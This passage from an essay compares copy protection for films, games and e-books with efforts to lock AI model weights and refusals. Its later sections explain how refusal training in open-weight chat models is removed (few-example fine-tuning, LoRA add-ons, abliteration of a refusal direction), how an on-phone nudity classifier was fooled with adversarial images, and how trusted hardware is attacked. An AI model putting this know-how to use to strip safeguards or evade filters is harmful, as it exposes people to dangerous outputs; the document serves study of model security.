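This rules out a universal obfuscator, but the proof relies on contrived programs. It does not show that the key in any particular film player can be extracted, or how long an attacker would need to do so.

The same paper proposed a weaker standard called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to meet this standard in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020). Earlier constructions depended on newer and shakier assumptions, and attackers had broken many of them. The 2020 construction is secure if four well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believed.

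Whether this would hide a key depends on the program. Suppose one version of a player has the key in plain sight and another version, equally long, does exactly the same job without revealing it. Their scrambled forms are indistinguishable, so scrambling the first version hides its key too. If every program that does the job reveals the key, scrambling can't hide it. The construction is also far too slow for a film player.

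Even with a fast and perfect obfuscator, users could still copy what the program shows them, as Eden did without learning LCP's secrets. They could also pass on the scrambled player along with the encrypted film, unless something tied the player to one machine. Hiding a key helps publishers by making a general tool such as DeCSS harder to write, but it does not stop individual films or books from being copied.

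### One copy for everyone

The darknet paper by Biddle and colleagues also explains how one unprotected copy reaches everyone else. They assumed that at least a few users would get a copyable version of any widely sold work, that people would copy what interested them if they could, and that fast connections would link those people. If so, copies would spread through what the paper called the darknet, which included file-sharing networks and friends swapping discs.

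Biddle and colleagues concluded that publishers have to compete with the darknet on price and convenience, and that stronger DRM can make this harder because it restricts what buyers can do with their copies, while illegal copies work anywhere. Eden, for example, had paid for a book that would not open on his e-reader.

The argument is convincing about where a popular film or book ends up, but it leaves out how long that takes. A novel may sell for decades, so a few weeks' protection matters little. Video games are different because the most heavily advertised ones earn much of their money around the release date.

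### Denuvo and the value of delay

Denuvo is an Austrian product, now owned by the security company Irdeto, that game publishers have used since 2014. It scrambles parts of a game's code and scatters checks through it. The game runs properly only if these checks confirm that the copy is activated for that computer. The traditional way to crack such a game is to find the checks and disable them. Most of this work has to be repeated for each game, so Denuvo avoids the failure of CSS, where one tool opened every disc. Once a game is cracked, though, people can still share copies of it.

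Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* follows the contest between Denuvo and crackers up to April 2026. Crackers needed about a month to beat the first version, which was unusually long at the time. An improved version held for about a year and a half, until crackers caught up in 2017 and were again releasing copies on the day a game came out. Denuvo added another layer of scrambling around 2018, and crackers had fully beaten it by 2019. From 2020 to 2025, only two people seem to have been working seriously on cracking Denuvo, and most protected games remained uncracked. Schneier's "couple of extra weeks" was a fair guess for DVD players but far too low for Denuvo.

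In *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in *Entertainment Computing*, William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina estimated what the delay was worth. The study covered 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Some lost their protection early and others late or never. In a passage quoted by TweakTown, Volckmann wrote that he based his estimate of the effect on revenue on "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked".

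Cracked games earned less than uncracked ones at first, but the gap shrank each week after release. heise online's *Games* gives the loss over the first twelve weeks as 15 percent on average, with a median of 20 percent. After that, so little revenue remained that a crack made almost no difference. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* puts the loss at about 20 percent for a crack in the first week and 5 percent for one after six weeks. At those rates, a game that would have earned $100 million uncracked earns about $15 million more if Denuvo holds for six weeks than if it is cracked in the first.

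These numbers are uncertain because Volckmann did not have sales figures and had to estimate them from Steam's user reviews and player counts. The method also works only if the timing of a crack is unrelated to how quickly the game's sales would have fallen anyway. Crackers choose their targets, though, and may well start with the games that attract the most attention at launch. Every game in the study had Denuvo, so the study can't measure how many sales publishers lost to people who refuse to buy games that have it. I still expect the basic pattern to hold, because most of a game's revenue comes early and a late crack has little left to reduce.

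Publishers seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Some have removed Denuvo from their games months after release, when it no longer protects much revenue but still annoys customers and, by some reports, costs a monthly fee.

In December 2025 a group called MKDev found a way to bypass Denuvo without cracking each game. The method uses a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath the operating system and controls what the software above it can detect about the computer. When Denuvo checks the machine, the hypervisor intercepts the check and returns a result that passes. The game's code stays mostly intact, so it matters much less how well Denuvo has scrambled it.

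The delay soon disappeared. According to Tom's Hardware, pirates had a bypass for *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of its release in 2026, and DSOGaming reported in April that bypasses were starting to appear before games came out. By 26 April, every Denuvo game except some in virtual reality had been cracked or bypassed, according to a Reddit thread cited by GamingOnLinux (2026). PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reported that Irdeto said it was working on updated versions.

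A bypass is a worse product than a crack, however, because users have to turn off important Windows security features and give a stranger's program complete control of their computer. Tom's Hardware warned that a bug in the hypervisor could expose all of their data, and even the bypasses' makers tell users to turn the protections back on after playing. Volckmann's games all came out before this method existed, so a bypass on release day may cost a publisher less than the 20 percent he estimated for an early crack. How much less depends on how many players accept the risk, which nobody seems to have measured.

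Traditional cracks have none of these drawbacks, and they have been getting faster. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reported that one anonymous cracker released five cracks in one day in September 2026, the month Denuvo sued. Notebookcheck noted that none of those games had come out in 2026 and that the work was still slow and technical. But Notebookcheck's *Crimson Desert Denuvo DRM removed* reported that the same cracker had already removed Denuvo from *Crimson Desert* less than six months after its release. Six months is well beyond the twelve weeks that mattered in Volckmann's study, so Denuvo had still protected the game for as long as its publisher needed, at least against players unwilling to use a bypass.

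## Signed code and locked hardware: from TiVo to encrypted weights

Denuvo's checks and LCP's secret profiles run on the user's own computer. A company that also makes the hardware can design it to reject modified software. TiVo, which began selling a digital television recorder in 1999, published the source code of the recorder's Linux system. Anyone could change and compile that code, but the recorder would not run the result. TiVo is the best-known exception to the rule that users who have the source code can remove a restriction.

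### How a recorder rejects changed software

Linux is under version 2 of the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a program to supply its source, so TiVo had to publish the code. It did not have to make its hardware accept other people's versions. According to *Linux for Corporations*, an article in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, a modified version needed the manufacturer's authorisation, "which you're certainly not going to get".

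A device like this relies on digital signatures. The manufacturer creates two matching keys: a private key, which it keeps and uses to sign files, and a public key, which can only be used to check signatures. Before releasing the software, the manufacturer computes its hash, a value that changes if anyone alters even one letter, and signs the hash with the private key.

When switched on, the device first runs a small program stored in a chip that the owner can't rewrite. This program computes the hash of the loader, which loads the operating system, and checks the loader's signature with the public key. If the signature doesn't match, the device stops. Otherwise, the loader starts and checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system can then check the programs it runs.

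An owner who deletes a restriction and recompiles the code gets a file with a different hash. The old signature no longer matches, and the owner can't make a new one because the private key isn't in the published source or the device. In this respect the lock is stronger than DVD encryption, because every DVD player had to contain a secret key. To run the modified code, the owner must replace the chip that holds the first program the device runs, or find a bug in software that the manufacturer has already signed.

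The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, objected that TiVo's customers had the source code but not the freedom it was supposed to give them. Version 3 of the licence, released in June 2007, therefore requires companies that sell consumer products containing GPLv3 software to supply "Installation Information", which means whatever keys or instructions buyers need to install and run modified versions. The requirement does not apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can replace the software, or if the product is meant only for businesses.

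The clause affects only programs whose authors chose version 3. The Linux kernel stayed under version 2, so manufacturers could keep using it in locked devices.

### Sun's DReaM

Sun's DReaM project, the "open source DRM" that Doctorow had criticised in 2005, applied the same idea to films and music. Its code would be public, and anyone could use it to write a player. But David Berlind of the news site ZDNet, in a post quoted by the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, wrote that only a player tested and signed by an independent authority, and unaltered since, could get the decryption keys. He added that the player had to run in a "secure execution environment", where no other program could take control of it and steal the keys or the film.

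The second condition was necessary because a signature protects only the player's code. On an ordinary computer, a user could leave the signed player unchanged and copy the film from the computer's memory, as Schneier had pointed out about DVDs.

Doctorow compared DReaM to a car with an open engine and "the hood welded shut". The Technology Liberation Front agreed that software people could read but not customise lacked the main advantage of open source. These critics were right to object to the "open source" label, but because users could not change the player, publishing its code need not have ended the restrictions.

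Open source DRM came up again in April 2013, when the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, was discussing DRM for online video. Jeff Jaffe, the consortium's head, suggested that DReaM had shown it was feasible. In a reply on the consortium's mailing list, Sivonen (2013) agreed that a player's source could in theory be published. A company trusted by the film studios could compile the player and build in a secret key that the studios' servers would recognise. A user who compiled the same source would get a different key, and the servers would not send any films. EDRLab keeps LCP's profiles out of its public code for much the same reason.

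Henri Sivonen, a browser developer, thought the more relevant question was whether players that users had built themselves could show the same films as anyone else's. They could not, because DRM starts from the premise that the user is untrusted. Sivonen later wrote that supplying films to players that users can modify "would amount to giving up on DRM". Better engineering would not change this, because it follows from the purpose of DRM. However, the DReaM project provides little evidence about how long locked hardware can withstand attack. Sivonen described the project as dead and said that, as far as he could tell, the major studios had never released many films for it.

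### A model kept on phones

A signature prevents people from changing a file but not from reading it. That may be good enough for a program that checks permissions. But someone who can read an AI model's weights can search them for weaknesses and then use those weaknesses against unmodified copies.

*Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) showed this with a model that Google puts on Android phones. SafetyCore, introduced in November 2024, looks for nudity and other sensitive content in pictures. Google Messages uses it to blur such pictures and display a warning. The model runs on the phone so that users do not have to send private pictures to Google.

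The researchers, from the company Skyld AI, found the model's unencrypted file in the data that SafetyCore had downloaded to a phone. They converted it into a form they could experiment with on a computer, then used the weights to calculate small changes to a picture that would alter how the model classified it. Google Messages blurred three harmless pictures that they had changed in this way. The same method can get an explicit picture past the filter, but the researchers chose not to illustrate this for ethical reasons.

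Because the model is the same on every Android device, a person who studies one copy can prepare pictures to get past the filter on other people's phones without tampering with those phones. Guyomard and colleagues concluded that an attacker could bypass the filter completely, whatever the picture. Their three published examples show that the attack works in the real app, but they are thin support for the claim that it works with any picture. Unlike the maker of an open-weight model, Google has a partial remedy. It can send phones a new model, which the altered pictures may not fool.

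Encrypting the file would have made the researchers' work harder, but they could still have extracted the model. Running a model means multiplying its inputs by its weights, which requires direct access to the weights' values, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference. The phone would therefore have to decrypt the model before using it, and Guyomard and colleagues note that someone with full control of a phone can capture the model then. To prevent this, the decryption has to happen somewhere the device's owner cannot see.

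### Decrypting weights inside a chip

Several chipmakers now sell processors that provide such a place, under the name confidential computing. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts the memory that the area uses. Other software on the machine can't read what is inside, even if the administrator runs that software. Chipmakers designed this mainly so that companies could process private data on rented computers without trusting their owner. It can also protect a model from the customer who runs it.

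NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, publishes a design for this. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers them to the customer, who can store and copy the file but can't use it. The customer then starts a developer-approved program inside the protected area. Before the program can read the weights, the hardware has to prove what it is running, a process called attestation. The hardware produces a report containing measurements of the software and the state of the chips, and signs it with a private key hidden in the hardware.

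The report goes to a key-release service, which checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the measurements match what the developer approved. If both checks pass, the service releases the key for the weights, and the program decrypts them in protected memory. If the customer has changed the program, the measurements won't match and the service won't release the key. Unlike TiVo's box, which checked the software's signature and would not start modified versions, the customer's machine can start any software, but only the approved version can decrypt the weights.

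Encrypted delivery is in effect DRM for AI models, because it lets customers use a model without being able to copy it. In NVIDIA's design, customers still decide which questions to send, where the answers go and what records to keep, and the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers. Customers can also try to find wording that gets past the model's refusals, and can switch the machine off. But they can't fine-tune the refusals away unless the developer provides a way to fine-tune the model. An output filter is also much harder to remove, because it can be part of the program that the hardware measures. Users of Stable Diffusion could delete its filter because they controlled the program around the model.

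People can run a model delivered this way only on approved hardware, and they can't inspect or change it, so it is not open-weight even if its encrypted file is free to download. NVIDIA lists confidential computing and open weights as separate ways to deliver a model. For the developer, this is closer to offering access through a server, except that the server is in the customer's building and the developer can't watch for misuse.

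### Products in 2026

Google has gone furthest in selling a leading model this way. In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises. Google already offered it on disconnected machines that Google supplied. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, April 2026) announced a preview of the latest Gemini Flash models for customers who use their own hardware.

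The hosting company Cirrascale announced a version on the same day. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a machine made by Dell with eight NVIDIA chips, which works without an internet connection. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said the model exists only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone violates the machine's protections, it shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to send it back. To get a new version of Gemini, customers can connect the machine to Google over a private link or exchange it for another.

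This description comes from the person selling the machine. Cirrascale's own announcement (2026) emphasised keeping customers' data private and did not mention protecting the weights. Buck's account of the project for NVIDIA, *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*, also emphasised data privacy. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page is more explicit about another project, listing Dell and SpaceXAI as using NVIDIA chips to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. According to the same page, protected models run at up to 98 percent of normal speed, so performance may no longer be a strong reason to leave the weights unprotected.

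Other companies are trying to make the method available to any developer. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on the Weight Custody Manifest, which the security company OPAQUE released in September. Developers use it to specify where a model may run, and can withdraw access later if those conditions change. An OPAQUE executive said that it "protects the model from the customer", unlike existing products, which protect the customer.

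The standard is a preview for developers. OPAQUE's public demonstration runs on an ordinary computer with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder key, so it doesn't test any protected hardware. Its 91 tests check whether the software follows the rules, but they skip verifying AI chips. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on protected Intel and AMD servers. Microsoft and Google hosted these machines, so the test did not involve a customer who had the machine in their own building and wanted to break into it.

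### Attacks on trusted hardware

Such a customer could open the machine and try an attack like TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix announced in October 2025. It targets the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker puts a small device between a memory module and its slot, records the encrypted data going to and from the processor, and works out secret keys from it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment used ordinary electronic parts and cost less than $1,000.

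A TEE.fail attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, but the attack then takes only three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Two similar attacks from the previous month, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on machines with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on machines with the newer DDR5, so it affects the newest protections.

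These requirements are hard to meet for a stranger attacking a cloud company, who would have to get into a guarded building, open the right server and take over its system. A customer who runs the server in their own building may already have all the access they need. Confidential computing is therefore weakest when the attacker owns the machine, which is the situation that matters most for locked weights.

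The manufacturers do not claim to prevent physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no fix, because the technology is not meant to stop such attacks. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise excludes them from what its design for delivering models protects against. These statements are hard to reconcile with VentureBeat's claim that even someone who has the Gemini machine can't get at the model. The machine may have extra defences against being opened, but Driggers's description is not an independent test of them.

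The keys that TEE.fail exposes include the ones that sign attestation reports. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could use these to undermine NVIDIA's protection as well, and run AI programs unprotected while making them appear protected. A key-release service that accepted the false report would send the key for the weights to an unprotected machine. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE's standard has the same limit, because a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as one made by the genuine chip.

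One successful attack could make a model available to everyone, because the attacker could publish the decrypted weights and the developer couldn't recall them. But a developer who leases locked machines to a few hundred banks and agencies knows who has them, and can inspect the machines or sue the customers. The film studios couldn't do that with the millions of people who owned DVD players. Locked weights are therefore more plausible for products like Gemini than for a model that anyone can download anonymously.

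Such a download would also face a practical problem on home computers, where many people run open-weight models. The security blog Unmitigated Risk notes that Intel dropped SGX, its older form of protected area, from consumer processors in 2021. Designs for smaller devices are still at an early stage. *Tessera* (2026) proposes a way to keep weights encrypted until they reach the AI processor in such a device, but it is a reference design and not yet a chip. It also does not address attackers who measure the chip's power use or radio signals, which can reveal secrets.

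Some attacks need no special equipment because they exploit flaws in the software around the hardware. Protected areas can be slow, so some designs do only part of the calculation there and let a faster, unprotected processor do the rest on disguised numbers. To save time, they prepare the disguise in advance and reuse it. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) shows that this reuse lets an attacker recover the weights. A design that keeps the whole model inside the protected area would avoid this flaw.

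### Purpose-built weight modules

A more ambitious plan is to build hardware designed from the start to protect weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "secure weight module", which would store a model and do all of its calculations inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. The weights would go into memory that can be written only once, with no path out. Users could only send the module inputs and receive outputs.

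The module would have the advantage of being simpler than existing chips. Gekker and colleagues point out that today's protected areas depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions that an attacker could misuse. It might be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that important parts of the design are secure.

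Banks use sealed devices to protect encryption keys, but those contain fairly simple chips. A weight module needs the equivalent of a full AI processor, which produces far more heat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that the enclosure must let this heat out without giving an attacker a way in. It also describes memory that erases itself when it detects tampering, but says such defences haven't been tested extensively on the powerful chips used for AI.

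Leading firms estimate that protection against attackers backed by a major government will take 18 months to four years to develop, according to Gekker and colleagues. They expect the complete module to be several years from production. For the most sensitive uses, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends specially built data centres and says they are possible with existing technology. But these protect weights by keeping them in a guarded building, so they don't help a developer who wants to give a model to its users.

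Even a perfect module has to give its user answers. A customer can collect many of them and train another model to imitate the original, a method known as distillation. The copy may be less capable, but its weights belong to the customer, who can change them freely. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning less detailed outputs, adding small random errors and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they consider the problem unsolved for many uses. Terence Eden copied an e-book from the screen without finding its key, and distillation similarly relies on output that the user must be able to see. But Eden got the whole book, while a set of answers contains only part of what a model can do.

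## Refusal training in open-weight chat models

Most developers who publish a model's weights train the model to refuse harmful requests and release it as an ordinary file, without encrypting the weights or tying them to approved hardware. The refusals are therefore usually the main restriction that comes with the model. They depend on the same weights as the model's other abilities, so one might expect removing the refusals to ruin those abilities.

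Removing a chat model's refusals has been cheap since at least 2023, and in May 2026 journalists did it in under ten minutes. The main reason is that refusal training changes much less of a model than one would expect from its effects.

### The first few words of an answer

A chat model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue a text. If asked for burglary instructions, it may well supply them. Fine-tuning then teaches it to answer questions helpfully and to refuse some of them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared the base and chat versions of two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, to find out what refusal training changes.

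The chat version of Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96 percent of its answers to 330 harmful requests, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" about as often. Researchers then made the base models, which had received no refusal training, start their answers with phrases like these. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the requests on its own, but to only 2 percent when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85 percent to 1 percent. Other refusal openings worked less well, but even the weakest brought the rate down to about 16 percent. The base models had learned from ordinary text that instructions seldom follow an apology and a refusal.

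Refusal training can succeed by changing little more than the opening of an answer, and Qi and colleagues found signs that it does. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The researchers took harmful answers and compared the probabilities from the base and chat versions at each position, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The two versions differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model tends to continue it much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50 percent as the supplied part got longer.

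The training process explains this pattern. People who write example answers to harmful requests begin with a refusal, because nobody naturally writes half the instructions and then breaks off. Developers later score answers that the model itself has produced. By then the model almost always opens with a refusal, so it gets almost no training in how to stop partway through a harmful answer.

Refusal training that mostly affects the opening words of a response takes little work to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on harmful examples and measured how often it gave harmful answers. The share rose from 1.5 percent to 22 percent after two gradient steps (single updates to the weights), 76 percent after four and 88 percent after six. Fine-tuning changed the probabilities of the first few tokens the most.

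Developers can train refusals to extend beyond the opening words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. This helps against people who supply the opening words themselves. It is less clear how much it helps against people who can retrain the model, since retraining can also change how the model behaves on later tokens.

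### Abilities under a wrapper

The research on opening words shows where refusals act, but it doesn't establish what happens to a model's knowledge of the subjects it refuses to discuss. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) used artificial tasks to examine in detail what a model could do before and after fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying abilities. It usually added a small transformation on top, called a "wrapper", that made an ability appear to have changed or disappeared.

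When Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on a task where the hidden ability was useful, the model began using it again after only a few gradient steps. They concluded that someone could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while training a model for an apparently unrelated task. Their tasks were far simpler than conversation, so this is indirect evidence about chat models. But experiments on chat models have supported both of their predictions, that removing the wrapper would leave the model's knowledge intact and that it could happen by accident.

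### Refusal as a direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) described an even simpler way to switch off refusals. As a model processes a request, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, as Stable Diffusion's filter did with the embeddings of pictures. The researchers looked for a direction in this space that separated requests the model refused from requests it answered.

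The researchers averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gave them a direction from "harmless" to "harmful". They repeated the calculation at different places in the model and kept the direction with the most effect on refusals. When they removed the part of the activations that lay along this direction, the model largely stopped refusing. When they added the direction to the activations for harmless requests, the model refused those as well. For example, Gemma, asked about the health benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous. Since the researchers could turn refusals off and on this way, the direction evidently helps to cause them.

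The result held for all 13 chat models they tested, which came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They could also make the change permanent by editing the weights, without more training or collecting any harmful answers. For a model with 70 billion weights, this cost less than $5 in computing. The technique is now called abliteration.

Billions of weights offer so little protection largely because much of the effect of refusal training passes through one direction among thousands, even though the refusals may be spread through the weights. An attacker can block that direction almost as easily as a programmer can delete a check. Blocking it does little other damage to the model. On standard tests of knowledge, science questions and arithmetic, the edited version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored within half a point of the original. Scores fell more on TruthfulQA,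 which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The largest model in each family lost between 1 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggested that the test's questions on conspiracies and stereotypes come close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

The edit did not remove every refusal. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, edited versions of Alibaba's Qwen complied about 80 percent of the time. Edited versions of Llama 2 complied with 61 to 80 percent of the requests, but with only 4 to 23 percent when Meta's standard safety instructions came before each one. Those instructions add little lasting protection to an open-weight model, because whoever runs it can leave them out.

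Later research has also complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including cases where a request was too vague or beyond the model's abilities, and found a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds were more like one another than like the other kinds. But pushing the model's activations along any of these directions had much the same effect on how often it refused, both rightly and wrongly. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, summarises two further challenges from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a trick that suppresses refusal can leave the signal of harm in place.

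Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what their direction meant, and that it might stand for something like "danger". A single direction now looks too simple to explain how refusal works. This matters less for whether refusal training lasts, because removing one direction was enough to stop most refusals in the models they tested.

### The experiments of 2023

Researchers showed that they could remove refusals before anyone had a good explanation. Xiangyu Qi of Princeton, who later led the study of opening words, and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on only 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). They then tested the models on 330 other requests that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted how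 many received a 5.

For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, this share rose from 0.3 percent to 50 percent after training on 10 examples, and to 80 percent after training on 50. By comparison, developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training. The model also complied with kinds of requests that were not in the training examples.

The other model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, was closed, but OpenAI let customers fine-tune it on their own examples. Fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its share of harmful answers from 1.8 percent to 89 percent. Ten other examples, which contained nothing harmful and only trained the model to put obedience first, raised the share to 87 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72 percent for Llama 2. OpenAI screened customers' training data, but neither set triggered its safeguards.

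A model offered through a company's fine-tuning service can therefore lose its restrictions even if the company never releases the weights. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing, and OpenAI could respond by screening training data more strictly or mixing its own safety examples into every customer's dataset. Meta could do neither for copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

Also in October 2023, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that safety training was no harder to remove from a much larger model. Llama 2 70B had been the most capable open-weight model at its release, and Meta had put a lot of work into its safety training. The researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained a small add-on that adjusts their effect, which requires much less memory than changing every weight.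 They needed one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models, and spent less than $200, including the cost of producing the training examples.

The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95 percent), and the altered one refused 5. The altered model also became more willing to answer requests involving copyright, which the researchers had left out of the training examples. A person read all of its answers to catch refusals that an automatic search for stock phrases might have missed. Its scores on two general tests rose by about one point each. Lermen and colleagues did not release the altered model or its training examples.

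Other people could have released an add-on that removes the refusal training. *Badllama 3* (2024), which removed refusal training from Meta's next generation of models, pointed out that such an add-on takes up less than 100 megabytes and that anyone can attach it to their own copy of the model. Only one person therefore has to make and share it. The paper estimated that removal took hundreds of hours of GPU time in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The largest model it tested, with 70 billion weights, took half an hour on one GPU.

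### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning a chat model for any purpose can weaken its refusals, because it changes weights on which they may depend. For example, a hospital that trains a model to write medical notes could end up with one that is also more willing to explain how to commit fraud. Okular's copy check is more robust, since adding an unrelated feature such as a toolbar button does not normally disable it.

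In their 2023 study, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. After one pass through the first collection, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 32 percent, and Llama 2's from 0.3 to 16 percent. A second collection had a slightly smaller effect. Training Llama 2 to discuss images raised its share to 19 percent. Harmful answers increased in every case, though by much less than when refusal training was removed deliberately. Higher learning rates and smaller batches tended to make the increase larger.

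The researchers suggested that refusals may have weakened because the model lost some of its earlier training as it learned new material, or because training it to be helpful worked against refusing. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, perhaps because the developers' safety examples had covered those subjects less well.

A careful developer can limit the loss of refusals by including examples of refusals in the new training data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduced the share of harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning from 32 percent to about 20 percent, still well above the share before fine-tuning. The effect was larger when the model was trained on the hundred deliberately harmful examples, where adding an equal number of safe ones cut the share from 92 to 23 percent. But only a developer who wants to keep the refusals, or a company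 that controls the training, would add such examples.

Accidental loss matters because the people responsible may not notice it. The hospital would test whether its model writes good notes, but probably not whether it still refuses to write malware. If it then shared the model, other users would get the weakened version. These experiments used models from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

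### What removal damages

Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals can worsen its answers to harmless questions, although Lermen and colleagues' scores suggest no loss. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with the removal of a refusal direction on Meta's Llama 3 models. Another AI model rated the altered models' answers to harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuned models usually scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, although larger models lost less. Models without the refusal direction scored about the same as before.

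Multiple-choice scores stayed nearly constant despite the damage from fine-tuning. A model can still pick the right option from a list after it has become worse at writing an answer, so Lermen and colleagues, who relied on two multiple-choice tests, could have missed a similar decline. The refusal-direction method is the more worrying of the two because it is cheaper and leaves the user with a better model.

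### A gap that grows with size

If removing a model's safeguards leaves its knowledge intact, the consequences depend on how much the model knows. Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tried to measure these consequences as a "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

Nobody has published a good test of whether models answer dangerous questions correctly, partly because the answer key would itself be dangerous. The researchers therefore estimated this indirectly, multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model complied with by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons. A model that complies with 4 percent of dangerous requests and answers 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly scores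 0.04 × 0.85, or about 0.03. If someone removes its refusals and compliance rises to 90 percent, the score rises to about 0.77.

They applied this to Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95 percent. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 percent for the smallest model to 85 percent for the largest, and removing refusals hardly changed it. Nearly all of the original models scored below 0.05, whatever their size. The altered models' scores rose with size, so the gap between the two versions widened. The researchers found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

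The exact scores don't mean much. Each question had four options, so a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score about 0.25 by guessing. A model that can pick the right fact from a list also may not be able to guide someone through a laboratory procedure. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledged that their score was only a proxy, and that two families of models were too few to establish a general rule. The direction of the result is still easy to believe, because larger models know more and refusal training does not remove what they know.

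A developer who tests only the finished version of a model will find that a large model is about as safe as a small one, even though the large one is much more dangerous once its safeguards are removed. As of mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek measured dangerous capabilities after removing the safeguards. OpenAI has since done so for its gpt-oss models.

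### Altered models in 2026

By 2026 removing refusals no longer required a researcher. In May the Financial Times worked with Alice, an AI security company, to test a free program that automates the process. The newspaper reported that it removed the restrictions from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, in an article republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model then answered a question about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 gave an answer about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories about child sexual abuse.

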